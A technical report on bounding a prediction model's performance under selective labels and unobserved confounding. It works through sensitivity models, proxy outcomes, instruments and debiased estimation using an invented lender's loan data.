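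Some papers state the model in terms of an unrecorded factor U, such as the impression an applicant made in the interview, instead of the outcome. Jin, Ren and Candès do this in *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects* (2023) and show that the same limit on the outcome's distribution follows. The odds of selection given the outcome are a kind of average of the odds given U, so they stay within the range that Λ sets for the odds given U. An analyst can therefore use the outcome itself as the unrecorded factor without losing generality, a point that *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* credits to the statistician James Robins. The model is called "marginal" because its denominator uses π1(x), which averages over the unrecorded factor, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) explains.

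Bayes' rule turns this limit into one on p0(x). Among all cases with traits x, a share π1(x)μ1(x) were selected and had the outcome, and a share π0(x)p0(x) were unselected and would have had it. The odds of selection among cases with the outcome are therefore

π1(x)μ1(x) ÷ π0(x)p0(x).

Dividing by the overall odds, π1(x) ÷ π0(x), cancels the selection probabilities and leaves μ1(x)/p0(x). The model requires this to lie between 1/Λ and Λ, so

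1/Λ ≤ p0(x)/μ1(x) ≤ Λ.

A marginal sensitivity model with limit Λ implies an outcome-ratio limit with multiples 1/Λ and Λ. Rambachan and colleagues prove this and use it to extend their results from outcome limits to selection limits.

### What the ratio leaves out

That derivation used only the cases with the outcome. The model also restricts selection among cases without it, and the same steps give a limit on the rate at which the outcome is absent:

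1/Λ ≤ (1 − p0(x))/(1 − μ1(x)) ≤ Λ.

Rearranging, p0(x) is at most 1 − (1 − μ1(x))/Λ and at least 1 − Λ(1 − μ1(x)). The full range under the marginal sensitivity model therefore runs

- from the larger of μ1(x)/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − μ1(x))
- to the smaller of Λμ1(x) and 1 − (1 − μ1(x))/Λ.

Suppose a third group has μ1 = 0.6 and the lender sets Λ = 2. The limit on p0/μ1 gives a range of 0.3 to 1.2 for p0, which is cut to 0.3 to 1 because a probability cannot exceed 1. The same limit on (1 − p0)/(1 − μ1), the ratio for the outcome's absence, gives 0.2 to 0.8. Together, the two limits give 0.3 to 0.8.

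The cap of 1 on the default rate among unfunded applicants is too generous. Suppose this group, like stratum B, has 400 applicants, 160 of them funded, and that 96 of the funded defaulted and 64 repaid. If everyone unfunded would have defaulted, all 64 people who would repay got loans, so their odds of funding were infinite, which no finite Λ permits. With Λ = 2, the chance of funding lies between 25% and 57%, so each funded person represents between 1.75 and 4 applicants. Giving each funded defaulter the maximum weight would account for 384 of the 400 applicants and leave only 16 for the repayers, who must represent at least 64 × 1.75 = 112. At most 288 applicants would therefore default. Of those, 96 were funded, so at most 192 of the 240 unfunded applicants would default, a rate of 0.8.

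For yes-or-no outcomes, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, combine the restrictions for the two outcome values with the fact that the probabilities sum to one. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, prove more generally that the marginal sensitivity model is equivalent to a limit on the ratio of outcome probabilities at every value the outcome can take. The combined range is also sharp, because for given traits x the data fix π1(x) and μ1(x) and leave only p0(x) to choose, and any value of p0(x) that satisfies both restrictions satisfies the whole model.

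Bounding the ratio alone is still valid, but in some groups it gives an outer region, wider than the full model allows. The ratio gives the tighter upper limit when μ1(x) is at most 1/(1 + Λ), and the tighter lower limit when μ1(x) is at most Λ/(1 + Λ). With Λ = 2, these thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. Both of the lender's strata have an observed risk below 1/3, so the limits of half and twice μ1 are exactly those of the marginal sensitivity model at Λ = 2, and all the earlier bounds hold under that model. At Λ = 3, the threshold for the upper limit falls to 1/4, and stratum B, at 0.30, is above it. The upper limit on p0 in B is then 0.90 under the ratio alone and 0.77 under the full model. Using the full model lowers the highest possible squared error from 0.215 to 0.202. The difference is larger for common outcomes, such as a test result that most patients would get.

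The translation in the other direction is also incomplete, because an outcome-ratio limit directly restricts the odds of selection only among people with the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues call this a partial converse. An analyst who defends a range by appeal to the marginal sensitivity model should therefore compute the limits for people with and without the outcome, which takes one more line of arithmetic.

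The limit also depends on whether the factor applies to the probability of selection or to its odds. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* describes a variant that restricts the probability. Bayes' rule then limits the true risk, because the probability of selection given the outcome, divided by π1(x), equals μ1(x)/μ\*(x). In stratum B, a factor of two on the probability lets the true risk range from 0.15 to 0.60, and p0 from 0.05 to 0.80. A factor of two on the odds gave p0 between 0.15 and 0.60.

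### Rosenbaum's model

Paul Rosenbaum developed an older model for studies that match treated and untreated people with similar recorded traits. It compares two cases directly, without using an average. According to *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025), the model assumes that two people with identical recorded traits may differ in their odds of treatment by at most a fixed factor because of unrecorded differences. Authors usually call this factor Γ, but this report calls it R to avoid confusion with the outcome-ratio limit.

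For a yes-or-no outcome, the two cases to compare are one with the outcome and one without. The earlier steps gave their odds of selection, relative to the average, as μ1/p0 and (1 − μ1)/(1 − p0). Dividing one by the other gives

[μ1/(1 − μ1)] ÷ [p0/(1 − p0)],

which Rosenbaum's model keeps between 1/R and R. In other words, the odds of the outcome among unselected cases lie within a factor R of the odds among selected cases. Solving for p0(x),

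μ1 ÷ (μ1 + R(1 − μ1)) ≤ p0 ≤ Rμ1 ÷ (Rμ1 + 1 − μ1).

For the group with μ1 = 0.6, the odds are 1.5. With R = 2, the odds among unfunded applicants lie between 0.75 and 3, so p0 lies between 0.43 and 0.75. The bounds on p0 always lie between 0 and 1 and do not depend on which outcome the analyst labels 1.

| Limit on unfunded applicants | μ1 = 0.10 | μ1 = 0.30 | μ1 = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome ratio, half to twice, capped at 1 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 1.00 |
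| Marginal model, Λ = 2 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Rosenbaum's model, R = 2 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| Marginal model, Λ = √2 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.21 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.72 |

Rosenbaum's ranges at R = 2 fall between the marginal model's ranges at √2 and at 2, and the same ordering holds for any R. If the selection odds of every pair of cases are within a factor of R of each other, each case's odds are also within a factor of R of the average, because the average lies between the lowest and highest odds. If every case's odds are within a factor of √R of the average, no two cases' odds can differ by more than a factor of √R × √R = R. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) proves both results for treatments that vary by degree, such as doses, and notes that the same distinction holds for yes-or-no treatments.

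For the lender, using R = 2 instead of Λ = 2 narrows the range for squared error from [0.119, 0.176] to [0.122, 0.161]. An analyst who takes a plausible value from a study that used one model and uses it in the other will therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty.

### Partial c-dependence

The economists Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier state their limit in percentage points. Partial c-dependence requires that knowing the true outcome change the probability of selection by at most c:

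|P(D = 1 given x and Y\* = y) − π1(x)| ≤ c, for y = 0 and y = 1.

With c = 0.1 in stratum B, the lender funded between 30% and 50% of the applicants who would default and between 30% and 50% of those who would repay. Since 48 funded applicants defaulted, there are between 96 and 160 would-be defaulters among the 400 applicants. Of these, 48 to 112 are among the 240 unfunded applicants, so p0 lies between 0.20 and 0.47. The restriction on repayers is looser here and does not change the result. In stratum A, the same c gives a p0 between 0.04 and 0.17.

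A probability is easier to picture than an odds ratio, but how tightly a fixed c limits p0 depends on the share of the group that the lender funded. If the lender had funded only 5% of a group with μ1 = 0.3, then c = 0.1 would allow the chance of funding among would-be repayers to be three times the average, and p0 could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.79. Under the odds-based models, the range for p0 does not depend on the share funded.

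Rambachan and colleagues connect this model to a cap on δ(x). By Bayes' rule, the change in selection probability among cases with the outcome is π1(x)π0(x)|δ(x)| ÷ μ\*(x). For cases without it, the denominator is 1 − μ\*(x). A constant cap on δ(x) therefore corresponds to a c that varies with the traits and depends on the unknown true risk. In stratum A, a gap of ten points could mean that no unfunded applicant would have defaulted. In that case, every would-be defaulter got a loan, so their selection probability changes by twenty points, from 80% to 100%.

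### Exponential tilting

Another approach picks a particular relationship between selected and unselected outcomes and calculates one answer. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, apply it to a model's performance in a target population whose recorded traits are available but whose outcomes are not. Their exponential tilt model takes the outcome distribution among cases with recorded outcomes, multiplies the probability of each outcome value y by e^(ηy), and rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one. For a yes-or-no outcome, in the notation of the lending example,

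p0(x) = e^η μ1(x) ÷ (e^η μ1(x) + 1 − μ1(x)).

Under the exponential tilt, the odds of the outcome among unselected cases are e^η times the odds among selected cases. The odds are equal when η = 0 and higher among unselected cases when η is positive. Rosenbaum's model limits this same odds ratio, so setting e^η = 2 gives the upper ends of his ranges at R = 2, which are p0 = 0.18 in stratum A and 0.46 in stratum B. Steingrimsson and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to rewrite the tilt as a selection model whose log-odds depend on the unrecorded outcome, with coefficient η.

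Each η determines every p0(x), and therefore any accuracy measure. The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of η and plots the results. To choose the range, Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest starting with a plausible outcome rate for the target population and solving for the η that reproduces it. Suppose the lender had reason to think that 22% of its 1,000 applicants would default if funded. Of the 640 funded applicants, 96 defaulted, so 124 of the 360 unfunded applicants would have to default. An η of 0.58 gives this number of defaults and a squared error of 0.157. Bounding the squared error with the same 22%, and with p0 between half and twice μ1, gives a range of 0.152 to 0.159, because the total does not determine how the 124 defaults are divided between the strata.

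One illustration of the method uses patients from the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which ran a randomized trial alongside an observational cohort, with death within ten years as the outcome. The analysis fitted a risk model on about half of the 430 patients who had surgery outside the trial, then used the other half together with the recorded traits of 337 trial patients who had surgery. The ten-year death rate outside the trial was 18.6%. Assuming that the rate among the trial patients was between half and twice that gave a range of η from −0.95 to 1.25, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of death by 0.39 to 3.5. The estimated Brier risk, the squared error for a yes-or-no outcome, ran from 0.11 to 0.27.

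Rambachan and colleagues object that users of this approach commonly report only a few settings. They also argue that few people know enough to specify the whole relationship between the two outcome distributions, and that any particular setting may be wrong. The first objection does not apply to the example from Steingrimsson and colleagues, who evaluated η in steps of 0.05 over their whole range. Choosing the tilting function is a real difficulty for outcomes measured on a scale, but not for yes-or-no outcomes, where a different function only rescales η.

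A more serious limitation is that the same η applies to everyone. This does not affect the bounds on the lender's squared error, because the error rises with the true risk in both strata, and tilting from e^η = 1/2 to e^η = 2 reproduces Rosenbaum's bounds at R = 2. Accuracy, however, is highest when the true risk is low in A and high in B. Tilting over the same range gives accuracies from 0.636 to 0.689, while Rosenbaum's bounds are 0.621 and 0.704. A single η cannot produce the remaining accuracies, which occur when unfunded applicants were safer than they looked in one stratum and riskier in the other. An analyst could let η vary with the traits, but would then have to search over many combinations, which the sign rule already does.

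### Reasoning about outcomes or about decisions

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit how far outcomes may differ between selected and unselected cases. They argue that when judges, doctors or managers made the past decisions, it is hard to say how much an unrecorded factor could have changed the odds of selection. Few people have an intuition about whether a judge's private impressions multiply the odds of release by 1.5 or by 3. Selection also often depends on more than one decision. An analyst may understand how a bank decides whom to offer a loan but know little about why applicants turn offers down. The two decisions could even have opposite effects on the average risk of those who borrow, if the bank rejects people who look unreliable in the interview while the safest applicants leave for a better rate elsewhere.

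One argument for selection limits is that they need few assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* points out that nobody can test a formula for how the unrecorded factor works, because the factor isn't observed. The marginal sensitivity model needs no such formula. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen attribute the model's popularity partly to its direct interpretation on the odds-ratio scale. Selection limits also treat the outcome and its absence alike, and they extend to outcomes measured on a scale, such as the amount lost on a loan.

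Limits of this kind have long been used in medicine. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded predisposition would have to be nine times more common among smokers than among non-smokers to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer. Few people found that believable, and the argument strengthened the case that smoking was harmful. It was easier to reason about who smokes than to guess how smokers would have fared without smoking.

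Bayes' rule converts either kind of limit into the other, so an analyst can state a limit in whichever terms are easier and check it in the other. The table shows what several default rates among unfunded applicants would imply about the lender's past decisions.

| Stratum | Default rate among unfunded, p0 | Would-be defaulters funded | Would-be repayers funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (equal to μ1) | 80% | 80% |
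| A | 0.20 (twice μ1) | 67% | 82% |
| A | 0.40 (four times μ1) | 50% | 86% |
| B | 0.30 (equal to μ1) | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0.60 (twice μ1) | 25% | 54% |

In stratum A, a fourfold difference in default rates means that loan officers funded half of the people who would default and 86% of those who would repay. That is a fairly ordinary amount of skill for officers who interview applicants, though an analyst who thinks only about outcomes might rule out the difference as extreme. In a low-risk group, a modest ability to identify risky applicants can concentrate the few who would default among the rejected, so a limit that looks cautious as a ratio of default rates may be too tight. The doubled default rate in stratum B requires officers to have been more discerning than the doubled rate in stratum A does, although both come from the same Γ. A lender that doubts its officers were so perceptive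 could justify a lower upper limit for B.

The amount of confounding may also differ among applicants with the same traits. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models*, present both a selection limit and an outcome limit for estimating treatment effects. Their outcome limit caps the difference averaged over the whole population, which is weaker than a cap for each x. They also consider a model in which unrecorded factors affect only a fraction of the population, and they limit confounding only within that fraction. This model might be realistic for a lender that knows its officers decided some applications from the file, without an interview. If the lender did not record which applications were decided this way, it would need to estimate the fraction or try several values.

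Lenders can sometimes set outcome limits using other data about the unfunded applicants, a practical advantage that selection limits don't share to the same degree. For example, a lender may be able to see whether a rejected applicant later defaulted on another bank's credit card, and can then base L(x) and U(x) on that record instead of a chosen multiple.

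## Limits derived from proxy outcomes and instruments

A rejected applicant's credit-card record at another bank gives the lender some information about that person's risk, and so do the loans that a more generous officer approved for similar applicants. Rambachan and colleagues show how to turn either kind of evidence into limits on the unselected risk p0(x). The lender still has to make an assumption about how credit-card repayment relates to loan repayment, or about how applications reach officers, but some of this can be checked.

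### Proxy outcomes

A proxy outcome is a yes-or-no result that is related to the true outcome and available for every case, selected or not. For mortgages, Blattner and Nelson used default on other credit products, and medical researchers have used later health outcomes. For the invented lender, the proxy is whether the applicant defaulted on a credit card.

The assumption is that, among cases with the same recorded traits x, the proxy agrees with the true outcome equally often in the selected and unselected groups. Let γ1(x) be the agreement rate among selected cases and m0(x) the share of unselected cases in which the proxy event occurs. Both can be computed from the data. Suppose that in stratum B the card and loan outcomes matched for 136 of the 160 funded applicants, so γ1 = 0.85, and that 60 of the 240 unfunded applicants defaulted on a card, so m0 = 0.25.

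If the assumption holds, the two outcomes match for 204 of the 240 unfunded applicants and differ for 36, but nobody knows which 36. If all 36 defaulted on a card but would have repaid the loan, then 60 − 36 = 24 of the unfunded applicants would have defaulted on the loan. If all 36 paid their cards but would have defaulted on the loan, the number is 60 + 36 = 96. The unselected risk p0 therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.40.

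For the general formula, let b be the share of unselected cases with a proxy of 1 and a true outcome of 0. Then:

- the share with both equal to 1 is m0 − b
- the share with a proxy of 0 and a true outcome of 1 is 1 − γ1 − b
- the share with both equal to 0 is γ1 − m0 + b

Adding the two shares with a true outcome of 1 gives p0 = 1 − γ1 + m0 − 2b. None of the shares can be negative, so b is at least 0 and at least m0 − γ1, and at most m0 and at most 1 − γ1. Substituting the extreme values of b gives

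|1 − γ1 − m0| ≤ p0 ≤ 1 − |γ1 − m0|.

Rambachan and colleagues obtain the same limits by solving a small linear program, and prove that they are sharp. In their main text they use a simpler version without the absolute values, from 1 − γ1 − m0 to 1 − γ1 + m0, which matches the full formula only if m0 ≤ γ1 and γ1 + m0 ≤ 1. Otherwise the simpler limits are too wide, though they never exclude a value that the full formula allows. In stratum B, γ1 + m0 is 1.10, so the simpler lower limit is −0.10. Because a default rate can't be negative, the range is effectively 0 to 0.40, which includes rates below 0.10 that the assumption rules out.

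The condition γ1 + m0 ≤ 1 means the proxy is no more common among unselected cases than mismatches are among selected ones. An accurate proxy for a fairly common outcome will often violate it. Rambachan and colleagues report that the proxies used by Blattner and Nelson and by Mullainathan and Obermeyer satisfy both conditions on average. The conditions may still fail for some x, so the full formula is safer.

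### When agreement differs among the rejected

The lender can compute the agreement rate only for funded applicants, and it might differ for the others. Some rejected applicants have no credit card, perhaps because the card companies turned them down too. They cannot default on a card they don't have, so a file that records them as not defaulting contains the same kind of misleading 0 as the original loan data. The new loan payment may also cause a borrower to fall behind on both debts, which would raise agreement only among funded applicants.

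The agreement rate also combines two kinds of error, missed defaulters and wrongly flagged repayers. Suppose that 30 of the 48 funded applicants in B who defaulted on the loan also defaulted on a card, as did 6 of the 112 who repaid the loan. The card then catches 62.5% of loan defaulters and wrongly flags 5.4% of repayers. If both rates were the same among the unfunded, p0 would have to be 0.34, the solution of 0.25 = 0.625 × p0 + 0.054 × (1 − p0). But the agreement rate among the unfunded would then be 0.836, not 0.85, because the card is wrong more often for defaulters, who would make up a larger share of the unfunded group. When the two groups have different default rates, they can have both equal agreement and equal error rates only if the card is equally accurate for defaulters and repayers. Equal error rates seem to me the more natural thing to expect from a proxy, though they require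 unfunded defaulters to treat their cards just as funded defaulters do.

An uninformative proxy can give a narrow range. Suppose a proxy equals 0 for everyone. In stratum B it would agree with the loan outcome for the 70% of funded applicants who repaid, so γ1 = 0.70 and m0 = 0. Both limits on p0 would then equal 0.30, which is the same result as assuming no unobserved confounding. A proxy that is rarely 1 also gives a narrow range, because the width is twice the smallest of m0, 1 − m0, γ1 and 1 − γ1, and m0 is then usually small. Before relying on a proxy, the lender should check that it separates defaulters from repayers among funded applicants with the same traits.

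The lender can also relax the assumption by allowing agreement among the unfunded to be up to ten points lower than among the funded. As many as 60 of the 240 card records could then mismatch, and the range for p0 would widen from [0.10, 0.40] to [0, 0.50].

Expert guesses raise the same difficulty. An analyst could round the estimates that Shen and colleagues collected to yes or no and use them as a proxy for recovery, but could measure the proxy's agreement with actual recovery only in patients whose outcomes are known. Shen and colleagues argue that the assumptions needed to infer missing outcomes are hard to justify when the decision that left the outcome unobserved depended on the same prognosis the model is meant to support.

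### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes the chance of selection but is unrelated to the true outcome among cases with the same recorded traits. The usual example is random assignment to decision makers who differ in leniency, such as judges or hiring managers. Researchers have also used the shift or day of the week on which a patient arrives at the hospital, and differences in when US states changed their banking rules.

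Suppose the lender assigns the 400 applicants in stratum B at random to two loan officers, 200 each. The lenient officer funds 140 of them, and 44 of those default. The strict officer funds 20, and 4 of those default. Together they fund 160 applicants with 48 defaults, as in the original data.

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Share funded | 70% | 10% |
| Share funded and defaulting | 22% | 2% |
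| Share unfunded | 30% | 90% |
| Possible true risk μ\* | 0.22 to 0.52 | 0.02 to 0.92 |

The last row follows the worst-case reasoning that Manski applied to missing outcomes. At least 22% of the lenient officer's applicants would default, because that many did. At most 52% would, if everyone the officer declined would have defaulted. Random assignment then does the important work: both officers see the same kinds of people, so the true risk is the same for both and has to lie in both ranges. For any number of officers z,

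largest λz(x) ≤ μ\*(x) ≤ smallest [λz(x) + κz(x)],

where λz(x) is the share of officer z's applicants who got a loan and defaulted, and κz(x) is the share the officer declined. In stratum B this gives [0.22, 0.52]. Without knowing who decided each application, the range was [0.12, 0.72], whose ends are the averages of the two officers' limits. The largest of several lower limits is never below their average, and the smallest upper limit is never above it, so splitting the data by officer cannot widen the range. (The largest and smallest values do complicate estimation, and Rambachan and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations.)

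To use these limits in the earlier formulas, the lender converts them into limits on p0(x) by subtracting π1(x)μ1(x) and dividing by π0(x). In stratum B, p0 lies between (0.22 − 0.12)/0.6 = 0.17 and (0.52 − 0.12)/0.6 = 0.67.

Here both limits come from the lenient officer's decisions, so the strict officer's decisions don't narrow them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that if one decision maker is the most likely to select every kind of case, including kinds that differ only in unrecorded ways, the lower limit comes from that person's decisions. The paper attributes the upper limit to the strictest decision maker, which appears to be a mistake. The upper limit is 1 minus the share of applicants who got a loan and repaid it, and under the paper's condition that share is largest for the most lenient officer.

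### Whether the assignment is neutral

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions for an instrument. Relevance means the instrument changes the chance of selection. Independence means it is unrelated to the unrecorded factors. Exclusion means it affects the outcome only through selection.

Relevance is easy to check, because the lender can compare how often each officer approves applicants with the same traits. But it can fail for the cases that matter most. If every officer declines a certain kind of applicant, the ranges for that kind are all 0 to 1, and comparing officers doesn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses such cases by treating the experts' agreement as information and adding it to the data. That is sensible if the experts agree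 because they know something, but they may share a mistake.

Independence fails if a branch manager sends doubtful applications to the most experienced officer. The lender can check whether recorded traits are balanced across officers, but not unrecorded ones. Independence is safe to assume when assignment is truly random. Timing is weaker evidence for it, because patients who come to the emergency room at the weekend may be sicker than those who come on a Tuesday, in ways their records don't fully show.

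Exclusion can fail even when assignment is random. A lenient officer may also set easier repayment terms or call borrowers who are late, and a judge who releases many defendants may attach stricter supervision. The true outcome would then depend on who made the decision as well as on whether the case was selected. If an officer's handling of loans could move the default rate in stratum B by up to three percentage points from the average across officers, the range for the average true risk would widen from [0.22, 0.52] to [0.19, 0.55].

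The data can sometimes refute these conditions. Suppose an officer funded 90% of such applicants, and 2% of the applicants were both funded and defaulted. The officer's range would be 0.02 to 0.12, which does not overlap with the lenient officer's range, so apart from sampling error, independence or exclusion must be false. Overlapping ranges are only weak evidence that the conditions hold, because ranges this wide would overlap under many violations.

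Many datasets have no usable instrument. Guerdan and colleagues studied roughly 48,000 records from a program for high-risk patients. The records did not identify the physicians, so the team used a marginal sensitivity model instead.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* used differences in leniency in another way, and Kleinberg and colleagues built their comparison of bail judges with an algorithm on the same technique, contraction. It estimates a model's failure rate and compares it with the failure rate of a stricter human at the same selection rate. The steps are:

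1. Take the cases that the most lenient decision maker handled and keep those they selected, since these have recorded outcomes.
2. Remove the cases with the highest model scores until the share remaining equals the stricter person's selection rate.
3. Count the bad outcomes among the remaining cases and divide by all the cases the lenient person handled.

In the lending example, the newer model splits stratum B into halves, B1 with a score of 0.20 and B2 with a score of 0.40. Suppose the lenient officer handled 100 applicants from each half and funded 70 of each, and that 14 of the funded B1 applicants and 30 of the funded B2 applicants defaulted. The strict officer funded 20 of 200, so contraction reduces the lenient officer's 140 loans to 20. It removes all 70 B2 loans and then 50 of the B1 loans at random, since their scores are equal. About 4 of the remaining 20 would default, a failure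 rate of 2% across the 200 applicants. The strict officer's rate is also 2%, so the model seems to do as well as that officer.

This comparison describes a joint rule, in which the lenient officer rejects some people and the model rejects more. On its own, the model would fund 20 of the 100 B1 applicants. On average, the lenient officer declined 6 of those 20, and nobody knows whether those 6 would have repaid. The other 14 would include about 2.8 defaulters, so the model's failure rate could be anywhere from 2.8/200 = 1.4% to 8.8/200 = 4.4%. Contraction gives 2% because it implicitly assumes that the declined B1 applicants would default as often as the funded ones. Rambachan and colleagues note that, in general, this approach returns a single point in the identified set. In this example, the set is wide enough that the model could be better or worse than the strict officer.

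Contraction also needs decision makers who differ substantially in leniency. It cannot estimate the failure rate at selection rates above that of the most lenient decision maker (70% here), and its estimates are noisy if that person handled few cases.

### Monotonicity

Many methods that use instruments assume monotonicity, which here means that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer would approve. The lenient officer funds an extra 60% of applicants and has defaults from an extra 20% of applicants, so under this assumption the default rate among people whom only the lenient officer would fund is one third.

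Rambachan and colleagues consider monotonicity particularly unlikely when the instrument is the random assignment of decision makers. One officer may worry about gaps in employment and another about a past bankruptcy, so each will approve some applicants the other declines. A single ranking of officers by leniency does not capture these differences or differences in skill.

The limits on μ\*(x) require no such ranking. Each officer's range comes only from that officer's own cases, and the ranges overlap because the caseloads are alike, regardless of how the officers decide. For example, suppose a third officer also receives a random group of stratum B applicants, funds 60% of them, and has defaults from only 6% of the group. This officer's loans to repayers cover 54% of the group, compared with 48% for the lenient officer. This would be impossible if the lenient officer approved everyone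 the third officer did, so monotonicity fails. The limits remain valid and become tighter. The third officer's range is 0.06 to 0.46, and combining it with the lenient officer's range of 0.22 to 0.52 gives 0.22 to 0.46.

With only the original two officers, monotonicity would not narrow the range, because the outcomes of the 30% whom the lenient officer declined would still be unknown. Rambachan and colleagues describe work by Arnold and colleagues that gets a single estimate of the average outcome for everyone by extrapolating across decision makers. A straight line through the two officers' figures, 2% defaulting at a 10% approval rate and 22% at a 70% rate, gives 32% for a hypothetical officer who approves everyone. That is within [0.22, 0.52], but it assumes the line continues through the 30% of applicants whom neither officer's data cover.

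### Using several sources together

The lender can compare what each source implies for stratum B. The last column gives the original model's squared error over all 1,000 applicants, with p0 in stratum A still restricted to between half and twice the observed risk.

| Evidence about stratum B | p0 | μ\* | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.12 to 0.72 | 0.104 to 0.215 |
| p0 between half and twice μ1 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.119 to 0.176 |
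| Card defaults | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.114 to 0.157 |
| Two loan officers | 0.17 to 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.52 | 0.120 to 0.183 |
| Card defaults and loan officers | 0.17 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.120 to 0.157 |

The officers' range is wider than the one from the chosen multiples, but a lender that assigned applications at random can defend it much better. The last row gives the overlap of the two ranges, which is valid only if both sets of assumptions hold. It may not be sharp, because comparing card defaults within each officer's caseload might rule out further values. If the two ranges had not overlapped, at least one of the assumptions would have been wrong, and the lender would have had to find out which before reporting any range.

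## Estimating the bounds on overall performance

The lender could find π1(x) and μ1(x) by counting because its recorded traits divided applicants into only two strata. A real application file holds dozens or hundreds of traits, and hardly any two applicants share all of them, so the lender has to estimate both functions with a statistical or machine-learning model. Statisticians call them nuisance functions because the lender needs them only to estimate the quantity it cares about.

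Rambachan and colleagues use debiased machine learning to estimate the bounds on overall performance, meaning measures that average over all cases, such as squared error and accuracy. The method corrects for errors in the fitted functions and evaluates each case with functions fitted on other cases. True and false positive rates need a different estimator because their denominators are also unknown.

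### Errors in the fitted functions

The simplest approach, plug-in estimation, puts the fitted functions into the earlier formulas and averages over all cases. Suppose the lender wants to know the highest possible true risk in stratum B when p0 is at most twice μ1. The correct values, π1 = 0.40 and μ1 = 0.30, give 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.48. If the software instead estimates π1 as 0.50 and μ1 as 0.35, the plug-in answer is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.525, an error of 0.045.

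Here the two mistakes partly cancel. Overestimating μ1 alone would give 0.56, and overestimating π1 alone would give 0.45. The lender can't count on errors to cancel, and it can't detect them because it doesn't know the correct values.

Machine-learning models tend to make errors like these systematically. To avoid fitting noise, they smooth their predictions, which pulls unusual groups towards the average. The lender funded 64% of all applicants, so a smoothed model could easily estimate the selection probability in stratum B as 0.50 instead of 0.40. Averaging over many applicants does not remove an error that affects them all in the same way. The error shrinks as the training data grow, but usually more slowly than ordinary sampling error.

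### Influence functions

An influence function describes how a quantity changes when the population contains slightly more of one kind of case. Suppose one more funded defaulter joins the 400 applicants in stratum B. The observed risk becomes 49/161, the unfunded share becomes 240/401, and the highest true risk rises from 0.48 to about 0.4865. Multiplying this rise by 401, the new number of applicants, gives 2.6. The exact influence, for a vanishingly small change, is 2.62.

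Influences average to zero over the whole population, so if we add the quantity the lender wants, here 0.48, to each case's influence, the results average to that quantity. We call each result the case's corrected value. For a funded defaulter in stratum B, it is 3.10. Statisticians call the function that gives these values the uncentred influence function.

With an outcome-ratio limit, the highest or lowest true risk is μ1(x) + (Γ − 1)π0(x)μ1(x), where Γ is the multiple of μ1(x) that applies. Its average needs only two ingredients, E[μ1(X)] and E[π0(X)μ1(X)]. Their uncentred influence functions, after some simplification, are

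- for E[μ1(X)]: μ1(x) + D × (Y − μ1(x)) ÷ π1(x)
- for E[π0(X)μ1(X)]: (1 − D) × μ1(x) + D × (Y − μ1(x)) × π0(x) ÷ π1(x)

Y is the outcome in the data file and is used only when D = 1. Each formula starts from a prediction and corrects it using the selected cases, whose outcomes the lender can check. A case's corrected value is the result of the first formula plus (Γ − 1) times the result of the second. The table shows this calculation for stratum B with Γ = 2.

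| Applicants in stratum B | Number | Value for E[μ1] | Value for E[π0μ1] | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, defaulted | 48 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 3.10 |
| Funded, repaid | 112 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Unfunded | 240 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

Only the average of many corrected values is meaningful by itself, so a single value such as 3.10 or −0.90 is not an estimate of anyone's risk.

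The sum of the two formulas simplifies further:

- selected case: Y + Γ × (π0(x) ÷ π1(x)) × (Y − μ1(x))
- unselected case: Γ × μ1(x)

An unfunded applicant in stratum B contributes the limit on their risk, 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. A funded applicant contributes their own outcome plus a correction for the 1.5 unfunded applicants they represent. If funded applicants default more often than the model predicted, these corrections raise the average.

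### Why the remaining error is a product

With the same wrong estimates, π1 = 0.50 and μ1 = 0.35, the corrected values are 2.30 for a funded defaulter, −0.70 for a funded repayer and 0.70 for an unfunded applicant. They average 0.50, so the error is 0.020 instead of 0.045.

Some algebra gives the general result. Writing π̂1 and μ̂1 for the estimates, the error that remains among cases with traits x is

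Γ × (μ̂1(x) − μ1(x)) × (π̂1(x) − π1(x)) ÷ π̂1(x).

In stratum B this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.020. The error is zero if either estimate is exactly right, however wrong the other is. For example, if μ1 is correct at 0.30 and π1 is still wrong at 0.50, the corrected values average exactly 0.48.

The product also shrinks faster as the models improve. If better models halve both errors, so that π1 is 0.45 and μ1 is 0.325, the plug-in error falls to about 0.024, roughly half its previous size. The debiased error falls to about 0.006, less than a third of what it was.

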